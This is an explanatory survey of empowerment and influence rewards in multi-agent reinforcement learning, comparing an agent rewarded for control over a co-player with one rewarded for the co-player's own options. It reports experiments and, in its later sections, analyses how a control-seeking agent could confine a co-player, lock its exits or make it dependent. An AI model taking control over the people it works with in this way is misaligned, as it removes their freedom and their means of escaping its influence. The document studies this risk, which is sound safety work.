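# Rewarding an agent for control over others versus rewarding it for others' own empowerment

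## What empowerment measures, and whose actions and future states it counts

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can change what it will later perceive. It comes from information theory and is measured in bits. AI researchers use it as a reward for robots and software agents, which then seek situations where they have many options and avoid those where they would be stuck. When a second agent shares the environment, the designer has to decide whose actions and whose future to count. The designer can reward the first agent for its own power over the second agent's future states, or for the second agent's power over those same states, and the two rewards can lead to very different behaviour.

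Many of these agents learn by reinforcement, which means they observe the state of their environment, pick an action, receive a number called the reward, and adjust their policy (their rule for choosing actions) to collect more reward over time. The reward usually comes from a task, such as reaching a landmark. An intrinsic reward needs no task, because it comes from how the agent interacts with its environment. Some designers reward curiosity, and others reward empowerment. When several agents act together, a cooperative task gives them all the same reward, while in a competitive task one agent gains what another loses. In a mixed-motive task, their interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, fishing crews all want the fish stock to last, but each crew also wants a bigger catch.

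### From mutual information to empowerment

The entropy of a variable Y, written H(Y), is the uncertainty about Y before anyone observes it. Four equally likely outcomes make 2 bits and eight make 3. Mutual information is the share of that uncertainty that disappears, on average, for someone who learns another variable X:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

The last term is the uncertainty about Y that remains for a person who knows X. The result depends on how often each value of X actually occurs. A telegraph operator who taps out the same letter all day transmits no information, although the line works perfectly well. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the largest mutual information that any choice of input distribution can achieve:

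C = max over p(x) of I(X; Y)

In 2005 three researchers at the University of Hertfordshire, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, proposed to treat an agent's environment as a channel of this kind. The agent sends by acting and receives through its own sensors. They put forward the same idea in a companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, and gave a fuller account three years later in *Keep Your Options Open* (2008). For an agent in state s, the n-step definition is

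E(s) = max over p(u) of I(U; Y | s)

where U is the sequence of the agent's next n actions and Y is what its sensors register after the last of them. Empowerment is thus the channel capacity from an agent's next n actions to its own later sensor state.

Klyubin and colleagues looked for a general-purpose guide that an animal could follow from moment to moment, because evolution gives organisms only sparse feedback and a single wrong move can mean death. They noticed that sugar around a bacterium, rank in a troop of chimpanzees and money in a bank account are all specialised measures of success, and that each widens the range of things an individual can do next. Othello players already used a crude version of this idea called mobility, the number of moves open to a player. Empowerment refines mobility by counting actions only so far as they lead to outcomes that the agent can tell apart.

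In a world without chance, an agent's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable sensor states it can reach. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) derive this result in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field. If every action sequence has exactly one outcome, knowing the actions removes all uncertainty about the outcome, so H(Y | U) is zero. That leaves H(Y), which is largest when all reachable outcomes are equally likely.

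Suppose an agent P stands at a junction with four open doors, each leading to a different room, and the horizon is one step. P has four actions, one for each door, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A fifth door adds nothing if P is too big to fit through it or if it leads to the same place as another door. *AvE* (Assistance via Empowerment; Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) makes this point with a robot that operates several doors for a person. Opening all of them gives the person no more empowerment than opening the two useful ones.

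### What an agent could do and what it does

Because the definition takes a maximum over all ways of acting, it ignores how the agent actually behaves. Klyubin and colleagues suggest imagining the agent's body with its controller removed. The distribution p(u) that achieves the maximum is used only to score the state, and the agent need never act on it. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) gives the example of an agent near a cliff. The agent may value a position from which it could jump, and still never jump, since it would have few options at the bottom. To choose an action, an agent typically predicts the state that each available action would lead to, calculates the empowerment of each state, and takes the action that leads to the highest.

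Other researchers drop the maximum. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) introduces the term effective empowerment for the mutual information between a person's actions and later states under the policies that the person and the assistant actually follow. A single current action replaces the sequence U. The later state is a random number of steps ahead, with nearer steps more likely, and the objective sums the information over the whole interaction, discounting later moments.

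At the junction, if P picks each door equally often, its effective empowerment is 2 bits, the same as its capacity. If it picks them with frequencies of one half, one quarter, one eighth and one eighth, its effective empowerment falls to 1.75 bits. If P always takes the first door, its effective empowerment is zero, but its capacity is still 2 bits because the other doors remain open. Effective empowerment can never exceed capacity, because capacity is the maximum over a set of behaviours that includes the actual one. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove a version of this for agents that observe the state as they go along.

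Effective empowerment is useful as a reward because it needs only samples of what people do and leaves out options that nobody wants. But a person with a settled habit scores low on it, and an assistant that maximised it would lose no reward if an exit that the person never uses were closed. Capacity counts that exit in full, but it also counts exits that are of no use to anyone.

### Horizon, sensors and noise

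The horizon n is the number of steps ahead over which empowerment is measured. Suppose that each of P's four rooms opens onto four further rooms. P can then be in any of sixteen rooms after two steps, so two-step empowerment is 4 bits. If P must instead leave every room by a chute into the same yard, two-step empowerment is zero, although one-step empowerment is still 2 bits.

Researchers first tested empowerment in mazes. In the maze that Salge and colleagues describe, the agent can move in four directions or stay put, so there are 5ⁿ action sequences of length n. On open floor, far from any wall, the 3,125 sequences of length five end in only 61 different cells, which gives an empowerment of about 5.9 bits. From a corner they end in 21 cells, or about 4.4 bits, so an empowerment-driven agent would leave the corner for the middle. Doubling the horizon to ten steps on open floor raises the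 number of cells to 221 but adds less than 2 bits. Empowerment grows slowly with the horizon in such uniform surroundings, but Klyubin and colleagues point out that it jumps when the horizon first reaches something different, such as an object that the agent can move.

Salge and Polani call the time horizon the central free parameter in calculating empowerment. A robot that looks only a few steps ahead on a person's behalf might push them clear of a pit. But it would have no reason to accept a restriction now, such as an environmental law, that prevents damage years later.

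Empowerment counts only differences that an agent's sensors can register. If P cannot tell two of its four rooms apart, three distinguishable outcomes remain and its empowerment drops to log₂ 3, about 1.6 bits. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024), a primer on measures of this type, gives the example of a robot that can push a box. Pushing adds nothing to the robot's empowerment unless its sensors register where the box is. Designers can therefore use sensors to direct what an agent seeks to control. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) do this in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, where each agent has a sensor that selects parts of its future state, and they find that the choice of parts affects the group's behaviour.

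Noise lowers empowerment even when every outcome remains possible. Suppose the floor at the junction is slippery, and a quarter of the time P slides into one of the three rooms it did not choose, each with equal probability. P can still reach all four rooms, but the capacity falls from 2 bits to about 0.8 because P's choice is now a much less reliable guide to where P will end up. In Salge and Polani's analysis, an agent's ignorance of how its world works has the same effect as real randomness, and so does a companion whose moves the agent cannot predict. An agent that maximises its own empowerment therefore tends to avoid unpredictable companions. For the same reason, an agent that wants to raise someone else's empowerment has an incentive to behave predictably.

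### Four channels between two agents

Let A be the artificial agent that receives the reward, and P the partner or co-player. Each has actions and a later state, so there are four channels to measure, from either one's actions to either one's later state. Salge and Polani describe the behaviour that each channel would encourage in a robot interacting with a human.

| Whose actions | Whose later state | Name | What A tends to do if it maximises this |
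|---|---|---|---|
| A's | A's | A's own empowerment | Keep itself working and mobile |
| A's | P's | Transfer empowerment from A to P | Stay where its actions affect P, with an incentive to take control away from P |
| P's | P's | P's own empowerment | Keep out of P's way, remove obstacles and threats |
| P's | A's | Transfer empowerment from P to A | Stay within P's influence and respond reliably to P |

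Transfer empowerment from A to P and P's own empowerment both concern P's future states, namely where P will be and what P will perceive. The first measures how much those states change when A's actions vary, and the second measures how much they change when P's actions vary. Shah and colleagues call an agent altruistic when it maximises another's empowerment, and they specify that such an agent is not maximising its own ability to influence the other's state.

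The calculation varies one agent's actions and treats the other agent as part of the channel. To calculate P's own empowerment, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues average over the actions that A's policy would produce, while Shah and colleagues treat A's actions as interference with P's signal. A can therefore affect P's empowerment by changing the situation P starts from, for instance by opening a door, or by changing its own behavior while P is acting.

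Suppose first that A stands by at the junction and none of its actions affects which room P ends up in. P's own empowerment is then 2 bits, and A's transfer empowerment is 0 bits. Now suppose that A picks P up and carries it to a room of A's choosing, regardless of what P does. A's action determines which of the four rooms P ends up in, so A's transfer empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. P's own empowerment is 0 bits, because struggling towards one door or another doesn't change where it ends up.

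P may visit exactly the same rooms in both cases, so someone who recorded only P's location could not tell free movement from transport. If A chooses among the four rooms at random, H(Y) for P's location is 2 bits, just as it would be if P wandered freely. But H(Y | U), where U is P's actions, rises from 0 to 2 bits, so the difference H(Y) − H(Y | U) falls from 2 bits to 0. Du and colleagues describe a practical example in which a person is trying to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could clear a path or carry the person to the far end. Either way the person gets there, but only a cleared path leaves the person able to go somewhere else.

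Carrying is an extreme case, and transfer empowerment can be high without any loss to P. If A calls out the name of a room and P goes there out of habit or trust, A's transfer empowerment is again 2 bits over a horizon long enough for the call and the walk. P's own empowerment also stays at 2 bits, because P could ignore the call and empowerment depends only on what P could do. Salge and Polani distinguish these two routes of influence, one directly through the environment and one through the other agent's perception and choice. But they add that when two agents compete for a shared variable, full control for one leaves none for the other. A high transfer value alone is not enough to tell which route produced it, or whether A is carrying P, giving advice or holding the keys to the doors.

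Two papers by van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues build this distinction into their definition. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020) and *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions with the Social Intrinsic Motivation* (2022) measure the capacity from one agent's action to the other agent's next action, whereas Salge and Polani measured it to the other agent's sensor state. One agent can influence the other's next action only through the other's observations and policy. Under this definition, carrying P about scores 0 bits as long as P's own efforts do not respond to A, and calling out room names scores 2 bits. The literature calls both versions transfer empowerment. Here the term means the capacity from one agent's actions to another's later state, and results for the action-to-action version should be read with that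 difference in mind.

Designers commonly add one of these quantities to the task reward during training. van der Heiden and colleagues add transfer empowerment, and Du and colleagues add the human's own empowerment, multiplied by a weight that sets its importance relative to the rest of the reward. To measure its control over P, A needs to know its own actions and what happens to P. To measure P's own empowerment, A also needs to know which actions P has available and, as Salge and Polani stress, how P perceives the results. An assistant that misjudges a person's abilities would expand options that the person cannot use.

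### How the numbers are computed

In a small deterministic world, the computer tries every action sequence, counts the distinguishable end states and takes the logarithm. When outcomes involve chance, the standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Salge and colleagues describe in detail. It starts by giving every action sequence the same probability, then calculates how much each sequence's outcome distribution differs from the average over all sequences. It shifts probability towards sequences with more distinctive outcomes, rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. It repeats these steps until the estimated capacity changes by no more than a small threshold. On the slippery floor it would finish at once, because the four doors are symmetrical and equal probabilities are already optimal.

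The number of action sequences is a problem for the algorithm, which needs the outcome distribution of each. Five actions over ten steps make almost ten million sequences. One remedy is sampling. For their grid worlds, Du and colleagues simulate 1,000 trajectories and take the logarithm of the number of distinct end states, where a state includes the positions of both the person and the movable blocks. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) likewise estimates empowerment in grid worlds from random simulated runs. Salge and Polani warn that counting sampled end states works well only where states are discrete, outcomes are certain and the possible futures do not spread out too much.

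Continuous worlds, such as those of real robots, have no separate end states to count. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) explains that Blahut–Arimoto is too slow there for a robot in operation because it needs many passes, each requiring computationally demanding sampling. Shah and colleagues approximate the dynamics near the current state by a linear system with Gaussian noise, for which an exact method exists. The method divides a limited amount of effort among the directions in which the agent's actions stand out most from the noise. With several agents, each in turn recomputes its best division while the others' stay fixed, until none can improve. Du and colleagues, working with human players, used a substitute that requires less computation, the variance of the end states over random simulated runs. This assumes that noise is weak and about the same everywhere. Otherwise, the variance would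 count random scatter as freedom of choice.

For larger problems, researchers train neural networks. Van der Heiden and colleagues train one to predict which action caused an outcome. The more the outcome improves the prediction, the more information must have passed from action to outcome. This gives a lower bound, so a poorly trained network can greatly underestimate influence. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* learns representations that link a person's current action to the states likely to follow, and uses them to estimate effective empowerment. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) departs further from the original formula. Its training method uses a pre-trained language model to estimate how unpredictable a person's next piece of text is. That unpredictability is an upper bound on the information that the person's action shares with the future, and it has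 to be estimated because nobody has access to the person's true policy.

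## Rewarding an agent for influence over a co-player: methods and results in cooperative and mixed-motive tasks

An influence reward is a bonus based on how much an agent affected a co-player. During training, it is added to the agent's reward for the task itself, such as collecting apples or reaching a landmark. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) described a method for calculating this bonus that later researchers extended and used as a baseline.

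### From a prediction to a reward

The calculation starts with a prediction of what the co-player P will do next, given what the agent A has just done. The program then replaces A's action with others that A could have taken in the same situation, keeps everything else fixed, and predicts P's response to each. It averages these predictions, giving each action the weight that A's own policy gives it. The average describes how P would behave if it took no notice of A. The bonus is the distance between the prediction for A's real action and this average:

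c = D_KL[ p(P's action | A's action, s) ‖ p(P's action | s) ]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. With several co-players, the program sums one such term for each. The full reward is r = αe + βc, where e is the task reward and α and β are weights the designer chooses. In their first experiment, Jaques and colleagues gradually increased β during training.

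Suppose that A whistles half the time and stays silent otherwise. P takes the left of two doors 90 percent of the time after a whistle and 10 percent of the time after silence. Overall, P takes each door half the time, so whistling and staying silent each give A a reward of about 0.53 bits. If P ignores the whistle, A gets no reward. Averaged over A's actions, c equals the mutual information between A's action and P's action.

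Like effective empowerment, this number depends on how A behaves. If A whistles 99 times in 100, its average bonus falls to about 0.025 bits, although P responds to each signal as before. A therefore has to keep varying its behaviour to earn the bonus, even when the best policy for the task hardly varies. Van der Heiden and colleagues raised this objection in 2020 and used channel capacity instead. Capacity stays at 0.53 bits in the example because it depends only on how P would respond.

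Jaques and colleagues at first took the prediction of P's behaviour directly from P's neural network, which is possible only when one program trains all the agents together. In a later experiment, each agent learned its own model of the others by watching what they did. These models were less reliable for agents out of sight, so an agent earned the bonus only for influence on those it could see. The researchers noted that this might encourage agents to stay close together.

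Both of these rewards measure influence on P's next action. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration*, measured influence on P's next state, which also covers effects that bypass P's choices, such as carrying P or opening a door for it. Their bonus compares two predictions of where P will end up, one that uses the states and actions of both agents and one that uses only P's:

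β log [ p(P's next state | both agents' states and actions) / p(P's next state | P's state and action) ]

Suppose a door opens only while A stands on a switch, and A has been on the switch in one out of ten of P's attempts to get through. Given only P's position and action, P's chance of getting through is 10 percent. When A is on the switch and P gets through, the ratio is 10 and the bonus is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, multiplied by β. But if A had been on the switch in nine out of ten attempts, it would get the same bonus for stepping off just as P arrived. The formula rewards A for any outcome that is unlikely given P's behaviour alone but likely once A's is also known, whether or not the outcome is good for P.

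### Speakers and listeners

Agents that train together can learn to rely on each other's habits instead of watching what the other is doing, and they may then fail when a partner changes its strategy. Van der Heiden and colleagues call this brittleness, and they proposed reducing it with a bonus for situations in which one agent's next action reliably depends on the other's last one.

In the main task, a speaker knows which landmark is the target but cannot move, and a listener can move but does not know the target. The speaker sends one symbol at each step. Both agents get the same reward, which increases as the listener gets closer to the target. When there are as many symbols as landmarks, the speaker can name the target. When there are six landmarks and five symbols, it has to steer the listener, for instance by using one symbol for "left" and another for "up".

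In 2020 the group tested an easy version with three landmarks and a hard version with six landmarks and six obstacles that only the speaker could see. *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2022) used three levels of difficulty. At the hardest level, the listener could see neither the landmarks nor a clear route past the obstacles. The main baseline was MADDPG, a standard method that trains a separate policy for each agent but evaluates each policy with information from all agents. The other baseline was the social influence reward of Jaques and colleagues.

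| Task and measure | MADDPG | Social influence | Transfer empowerment (action to action) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, easy: target reached | 92.0% | 88.0% | 91.1% |
| 2020, hard: target reached | 40.5% | 31.5% | 61.1% |
| 2020, hard: obstacles hit | 49.4% | 51.2% | 31.1% |
| 2022, simple: average distance from target | 0.221 | 0.716 | 0.414 |
| 2022, challenging: average distance from target | 0.440 | 0.949 | 0.460 |
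| 2022, hard: average distance from target | 0.520 | 1.076 | 0.440 |
| 2022, hard: obstacles hit | 0.603 | 0.220 | 0.266 |

The bonus helped in both hard tasks, where the speaker had to steer the listener past obstacles. The challenging task of 2022 also required steering, but the bonus made little difference. When naming the target was enough, the bonus made little difference in 2020 and did harm in the simple task of 2022, where the listener ended up almost twice as far from the target as it did without the bonus. Van der Heiden and colleagues suggest that an extra incentive can interfere with a simple strategy that is easy to find. In the hard task, the speaker gained nearly perfect control over the listener's movements, and one symbol came to mean "wait", an action that the baseline listener never used.

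The 2022 experiments added transfer empowerment to MADDPG, whereas the social influence agents learned by a decentralised method, so the gap between their results may come partly from the training method rather than the reward. The 2022 learning curves average only three training runs, and they do not show the hoped-for increase in learning speed from the bonus.

Neither paper directly tested brittleness. The agents' partners changed only because they were also learning, and both papers leave testing with unfamiliar partners to future work.

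In the 2020 paper's second task, three agents had to spread out over three landmarks. Transfer empowerment raised the success rate from 80.5 to 89.9 percent, and a related reward, joint empowerment, raised it to 95.9 percent and cut collisions from 53.3 to 13.3 percent. Joint empowerment is the capacity from all agents' combined actions to the next state of the whole environment, so it measures the group's influence on the environment rather than one agent's influence on another. In the third task, three simulated cars shared a road, and joint empowerment lowered collisions at junctions from 12.7 to 5.6 percent. Van der Heiden and colleagues did not report results for transfer empowerment with the cars.

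### Cleanup and Harvest

Jaques and colleagues tested five agents in two mixed-motive games, Cleanup and Harvest, where each agent earns one point for every apple it collects. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and an agent can't pick apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where other apples remain nearby, so a group that picks too quickly strips the field. Agents can also give up one point to fire a beam that takes 50 points from any agent it hits. In both games, an agent gains in the short run by grabbing apples, but the group does better if agents show restraint or share the cleaning.

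The table gives the total reward of all five agents at the end of training. A3C is a standard learning algorithm that uses only the task reward. Inequity aversion, an earlier method, penalises agents whose rewards differ too much from the group's.

| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| A3C | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Basic influence, on visible actions | 190 | 1,073 |
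| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence computed from a learned model of others | 392 | 588 |

All three influence methods beat A3C in both games, but none beat inequity aversion in both. The learned model gave the best result in Cleanup and the weakest of the three influence results in Harvest. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) compares learning speed in Cleanup using published learning curves. Inequity aversion reached about 250 points after 160 million steps, while social influence reached 200 after 300 million. However, inequity aversion requires agents to see one another's rewards, which the influence methods don't.

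Jaques and colleagues also ran each experiment without the influence reward. Depending on the experiment, the agents in these control runs could see each other's actions, send messages or train a model of the others. They scored lower than the agents rewarded for influence for most or all of training, so the gains came from the reward and not just from the additional information or network parts.

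How the agents achieved the gains is less certain. In one Cleanup run, Jaques and colleagues trained a single agent to seek influence. The other four wandered while waiting for apples to grow, but the influencer moved only to go after an apple. When it set off, a nearby agent could tell that there was an apple outside its own field of view and changed its plans. When the influencer turned away from the apple patch, an agent cleaning the river could tell that nothing had grown yet. The researchers compare this signalling to the waggle dance of bees, and they found a similar effect in Harvest. But these observations come from high-scoring runs, and the researchers did not measure how much of the extra reward came from signalling.

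A high score in Harvest does not always come from cooperation. Jaques and colleagues excluded runs in which one agent never learned to pick apples, because a group with one fewer picker scores well even if no one holds back. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) found a similar problem in Commons Harvest, a similar game. A control condition that only rescaled each agent's own reward, using no information about the others, gave the worst-off agent a better result than any other method tested. The influence agents kept their lead when Jaques and colleagues weighted total reward by how equally the agents shared it, but that would not rule out an explanation other than cooperation.

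### Exploration with a shared reward

Wang and colleagues used influence for a different problem, exploration. When a team is rewarded only after a long series of coordinated steps, agents that explore separately may never find the reward. Each agent in their experiments had a curiosity bonus for visiting new states and an influence bonus that drew it to places where it could affect its teammate's movements.

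One task is a maze with two rooms joined by a door, with a switch on each side. The team gets 1,000 points when both agents have reached the second room, so one must hold the door open for the other, who then does the same from the far side. Agents with the influence bonus learned this faster than agents trained with any other method tested. Agents trained with the social influence reward of Jaques and colleagues did not solve the maze in the training time allowed, even with a curiosity reward added. In another task, two agents had to push a heavy box that moved only when both pushed in the same direction at the same time. Agents trained with the baseline methods earned hardly any reward, whereas the influence bonus rewarded agents as soon as they got the box to move at all.

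Agents rewarded only for influence could also waste time on influence that didn't help with the task. In a four-room maze, three rooms were behind doors and only one of those contained a reward. After 7,400 training updates, agents with the plain influence bonus still treated the three doors as equally interesting. Wang and colleagues tested a second bonus, which multiplies the influence on P's movement by the value of the state that P reaches. In the earlier door example, the multiplier is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so A receives nine tenths of that value, before discounting and weighting, and receives nothing for letting P into a worthless room. The program also gives A a share of P's curiosity bonus. Agents with the second bonus came to favour the door to the reward and outperformed those with the first in the four-room maze, although the first bonus worked better where every opportunity for influence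 also served the task.

Another control rewarded each agent with its teammate's expected future reward, without separating out the agent's own contribution. The resulting signal was noisy and the control worked poorly, so the comparison with what would have happened anyway seems to be an important part of the method.

### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Shah and colleagues note that Jaques and colleagues' method rewards an agent for influence whether or not that influence benefits anyone. Several recent methods try to correct this by tying influence to a measure of benefit. *PIMAEX* (2025) adds a term that multiplies A's influence on P by P's own reward. If A's whistle has 0.53 bits of influence on P and P then gains 2 points, the term adds 1.06 to A's reward before weighting. If P loses 2 points, it subtracts 1.06.

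*MAGIC* (2026) applies the idea to future states. A learned model of the environment simulates several steps ahead, once with A's real action and once with a different one, while the other agents' current actions stay the same. The difference in the teammates' predicted states is the influence score. A gate that depends on whether the team is doing better than expected filters this score before it goes into A's reward. The gate serves much the same purpose as checking P's reward in a shared task, but it might not in a mixed-motive task, where the team's total can rise while one member loses.

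Other researchers have narrowed what counts as influence, largely replacing influence over a co-player with influence over the shared environment. *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) directs all agents' influence towards the same key parts of the environment's state, so that their efforts add up. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts only parts of the state that respond directly to an agent's action. It compares the predicted change from the agent's chosen action with the average change across its alternatives, and adds the weighted result to the team reward.

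### Why influence often led to help

A plausible explanation for these results is that the tasks themselves discouraged harmful influence. The agents' rewards were shared or partly aligned, co-players could ignore an influencer that didn't help them, and there were few ways to hinder a co-player. The experiments support some of these points better than others.

The case for aligned rewards is strongest when the whole team shares one reward, as in the tasks of van der Heiden and Wang. In those tasks, an agent that hinders its teammate also loses task reward. In the four-room maze, influence also helped more when it was tied to the task. But the plain bonus in that maze only wasted effort and did no harm, and neither group varied how much the agents' interests conflicted.

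The alignment of agents' interests explains less about the results in Harvest. *SocialJax* (2025), a set of test environments for such dilemmas, measured how much of their reward agents must share before the group does about as well as it can. In an open version of Harvest, the agents needed a fully common reward. If the map that Jaques and colleagues used is similar, their agents' interests were far from aligned. Rewarding influence still raised the group's total reward considerably.

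A common goal does not guarantee that every agent benefits. Jaques and colleagues also trained agents to increase the whole group's reward. These agents achieved a higher total, but in every Cleanup solution that scored above 20 points, at least one agent did not earn a positive reward.

The freedom to ignore an influencer matters most when agents influence each other through messages. Jaques and colleagues argue that a listener trained only on its own task reward will respond to a message only if the message helps it earn more. Two of their findings fit this argument. Influence was above its average in fewer than 10 percent of time steps, which suggests that listeners were selective. The agents that messages influenced most also tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest over 100 combinations of settings and random starts. This correlation does not show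 that listening caused the higher reward, because a well-chosen setting could improve both. Jaques and colleagues also point out that their agents met repeatedly, so a speaker that misled others would lose its influence, and that this protection might be missing in a single encounter.

In other experiments, the co-player was not really free to ignore the influencer. The best setting for basic influence in Cleanup also rewarded the agents being influenced, and van der Heiden and colleagues trained the listener to react. *Wanting to be Understood* (2025) suggests that this responsiveness can be useful. In one of its tasks, an agent with private information had to get another agent to move to the correct half of a line. Performance fell when both agents sought to influence and neither was rewarded for being influenced. The listener's willingness to be influenced may therefore have contributed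 as much to some of the good results as its ability to refuse.

There is least evidence on whether it mattered that agents had few ways to restrain a co-player. Jaques and colleagues built a small test in which one agent is trapped in a box and another can either release it or keep eating from an unlimited supply of apples. Ordinary A3C agents never opened the box, while agents rewarded for influence opened it in 88 percent of runs. Releasing the trapped agent gave it more ways to respond, and so gave the other agent more to influence. But agents could only open the box, not close it, so the test could not show whether the same reward would lead an agent to shut a co-player in if that gave it more control.

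Agents in Cleanup and Harvest could use the fining beam to coerce each other. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may influence others in uncooperative ways, but they do not report how often influence agents fired the beam. Other learners have used it. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, one method ended with a collective return of −1,935 in Commons Harvest, which is possible only if the agents shoot at each other. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) uses a version of Harvest in which agents can stun their neighbours. Its two-player form has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, with stunning as part of the uncooperative strategy. A direct test would give influence-seeking agents such an action and vary the reward they lose by using it, while leaving the rest of the game unchanged.

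## How control over a co-player can be gained by confinement and dependence

In the box test of Jaques and colleagues, an agent that sought influence could release a trapped co-player but could not trap a free one. An agent that can do both and is rewarded for transfer empowerment has a reason to restrain its co-player, because many of the co-player's own choices count as noise in the formula.

### A co-player's choices as noise

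At the four-door junction, A's transfer empowerment is the maximum of H(Y) − H(Y | U), where U is now A's action and Y is P's room. The first term cannot exceed 2 bits. Choices P makes independently of A add to the second term, much as the slippery floor did when U was P's action.

Suppose A carries P towards one of four rooms, but half the time P breaks free and runs into a room it chooses itself, picking each of the four with equal probability. P then ends up in the room A chose 62.5 percent of the time and in each of the others 12.5 percent of the time. A's transfer empowerment is 0.45 bits, and it would rise to 2 bits if P could never break free. If A picks rooms at random, P's own empowerment is also 0.45 bits, but it would fall to zero if P could never break free.

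A could raise its score without restraining P more firmly if it learned to predict when P would break free. It would then have 2 bits on half the occasions and none on the others, an average of 1 bit. Restraining P would raise the score more.

However, A loses influence if it removes choices that respond to A. For example, if P walks to whichever room A calls out, freezing P in place would end that influence. Van der Heiden and colleagues designed their version of the measure, transfer empowerment, for this case. It therefore favours a P that moves when A wants it to and does little else. A can get such a P by being worth listening to or by removing P's alternatives.

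Salge and Polani pointed out that unpredictable companions also reduce an agent's power over its own future. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a research agenda, adds that the agent's empowerment can stay high if its companions behave very regularly or submissively. The agenda presents this as a theoretical possibility and reports no experiment on it.

### Holding the keys and using them

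Now suppose P is back at the junction and can walk freely, and A has a key to each of the four doors. P has to leave by one of them within the horizon. A can lock three doors to decide which room P enters, or it can leave all four open. Since A can bring about any of the four outcomes, its transfer empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, even if it never locks a door.

The table compares four ways A might behave. P's own empowerment is averaged over A's policy, and if P tries a locked door, it goes through the open one instead.

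| What A does | Transfer empowerment | Mutual information between A's actions and P's room | P's own empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves every door open | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Locks three doors on half of P's visits, at random | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0.45 bits |
| Locks three doors on every visit, at random | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Locks the same three doors on every visit | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

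With a reward based on capacity, A earns the same amount for holding the keys whether P is free or shut in. With a reward based on realised mutual information, like the influence bonus of Jaques and colleagues, A earns only by using the keys. As with the whistle, A must also vary what it does. If it locks the same three doors every time, it earns nothing, even though P has no choice at all.

Capacity is the safer reward only while A's position is secure, because A then has no reason to turn a key. If P has copies of the keys, A's locks have no effect and its transfer empowerment is zero, so A gains 2 bits by taking the copies away. Or suppose one of the four rooms has an exit to the street, where A can no longer affect P. If A's reward adds up transfer empowerment over time, A benefits from permanently locking the door to that room. This lowers P's own empowerment only from 2 bits to log₂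 3, or about 1.6, even though P loses its only way out of A's control.

The action-to-action version of transfer empowerment gives A nothing for carrying P around, but A can still gain control over P by using locks. If P can see which door is open and heads for it, A's choice of lock determines P's next action, so A again has 2 bits. A would have 0 bits only if P tried doors without looking.

### Power that its holder does not use

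Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom gives the nearest philosophical description of the key-holder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) explains that, on this view, someone who could interfere with a person's choices at will makes that person less free, even without ever interfering. The standard example is a slaveholder who leaves the people he enslaves alone. Dorothea Gädeke's *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (2019) cites Pettit's definition, which sets three conditions. The dominating party must be able to interfere, must be able to do so arbitrarily, and must have this power over at least some choices that would otherwise be open to the other person.

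A meets these conditions at the junction. It can lock the doors, it answers to nobody, and the choice of door would otherwise be P's. P's own empowerment is 2 bits, but only because A's current policy leaves the doors open. Pettit denies that this kind of self-restraint reduces domination. He asks for external checks that remove the option of interfering or keep the powerful party from considering it.

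Transfer empowerment partly matches this demand. If a third party confiscates the keys, A's capacity drops to zero, as it should on Pettit's account. If the third party instead fines A for every locked door, the capacity stays at 2 bits, because the calculation includes every action available to A, whatever the penalty. Some philosophers would count the fine as protection for P, because they argue that what matters is what someone can do without risking punishment. This view also answers the complaint that Pettit's theory makes every parent and nurse a dominator. To follow it, a designer would have to exclude from the calculation any action that would put A at risk of a penalty.

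Other critics of Pettit say that only actual or attempted interference dominates. Their position resembles measuring control by realised mutual information, which is zero for a key-holder who never locks a door. Pettit's defenders reply that this view would count women as undominated if they avoid interference from men by ingratiating themselves or keeping out of the way. Realised mutual information can miss control at the junction in the same way. Suppose P fears the locks and enters only the rooms it believes A would approve of, so A never has to lock a door. The keys then shape everything P does, but the mutual information is still zero because A's action never varies.

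Capacity has the opposite fault of counting too much, since a trusted adviser whose every suggestion P follows has 2 bits, the same as a jailer. Philosophers raise a version of this problem against Pettit when they ask whether a naturally persuasive person dominates the gullible. Gädeke answers by considering the two parties' standing in society. A mugger has a passing opportunity to interfere with a victim, whereas laws and customs support a slaveholder's power. A channel between two agents does not represent this difference.

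Philosophers also disagree about whether a machine could dominate anyone. Pettit and his followers hold that only agents can dominate, meaning beings that act intentionally on their beliefs and desires, or groups of such beings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy challenges this view with the case of warehouse workers who get their tasks and penalties from an algorithm and have no human manager to object to. This case is less difficult for those who think social structures can dominate than it is for Pettit.

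### What refusal costs

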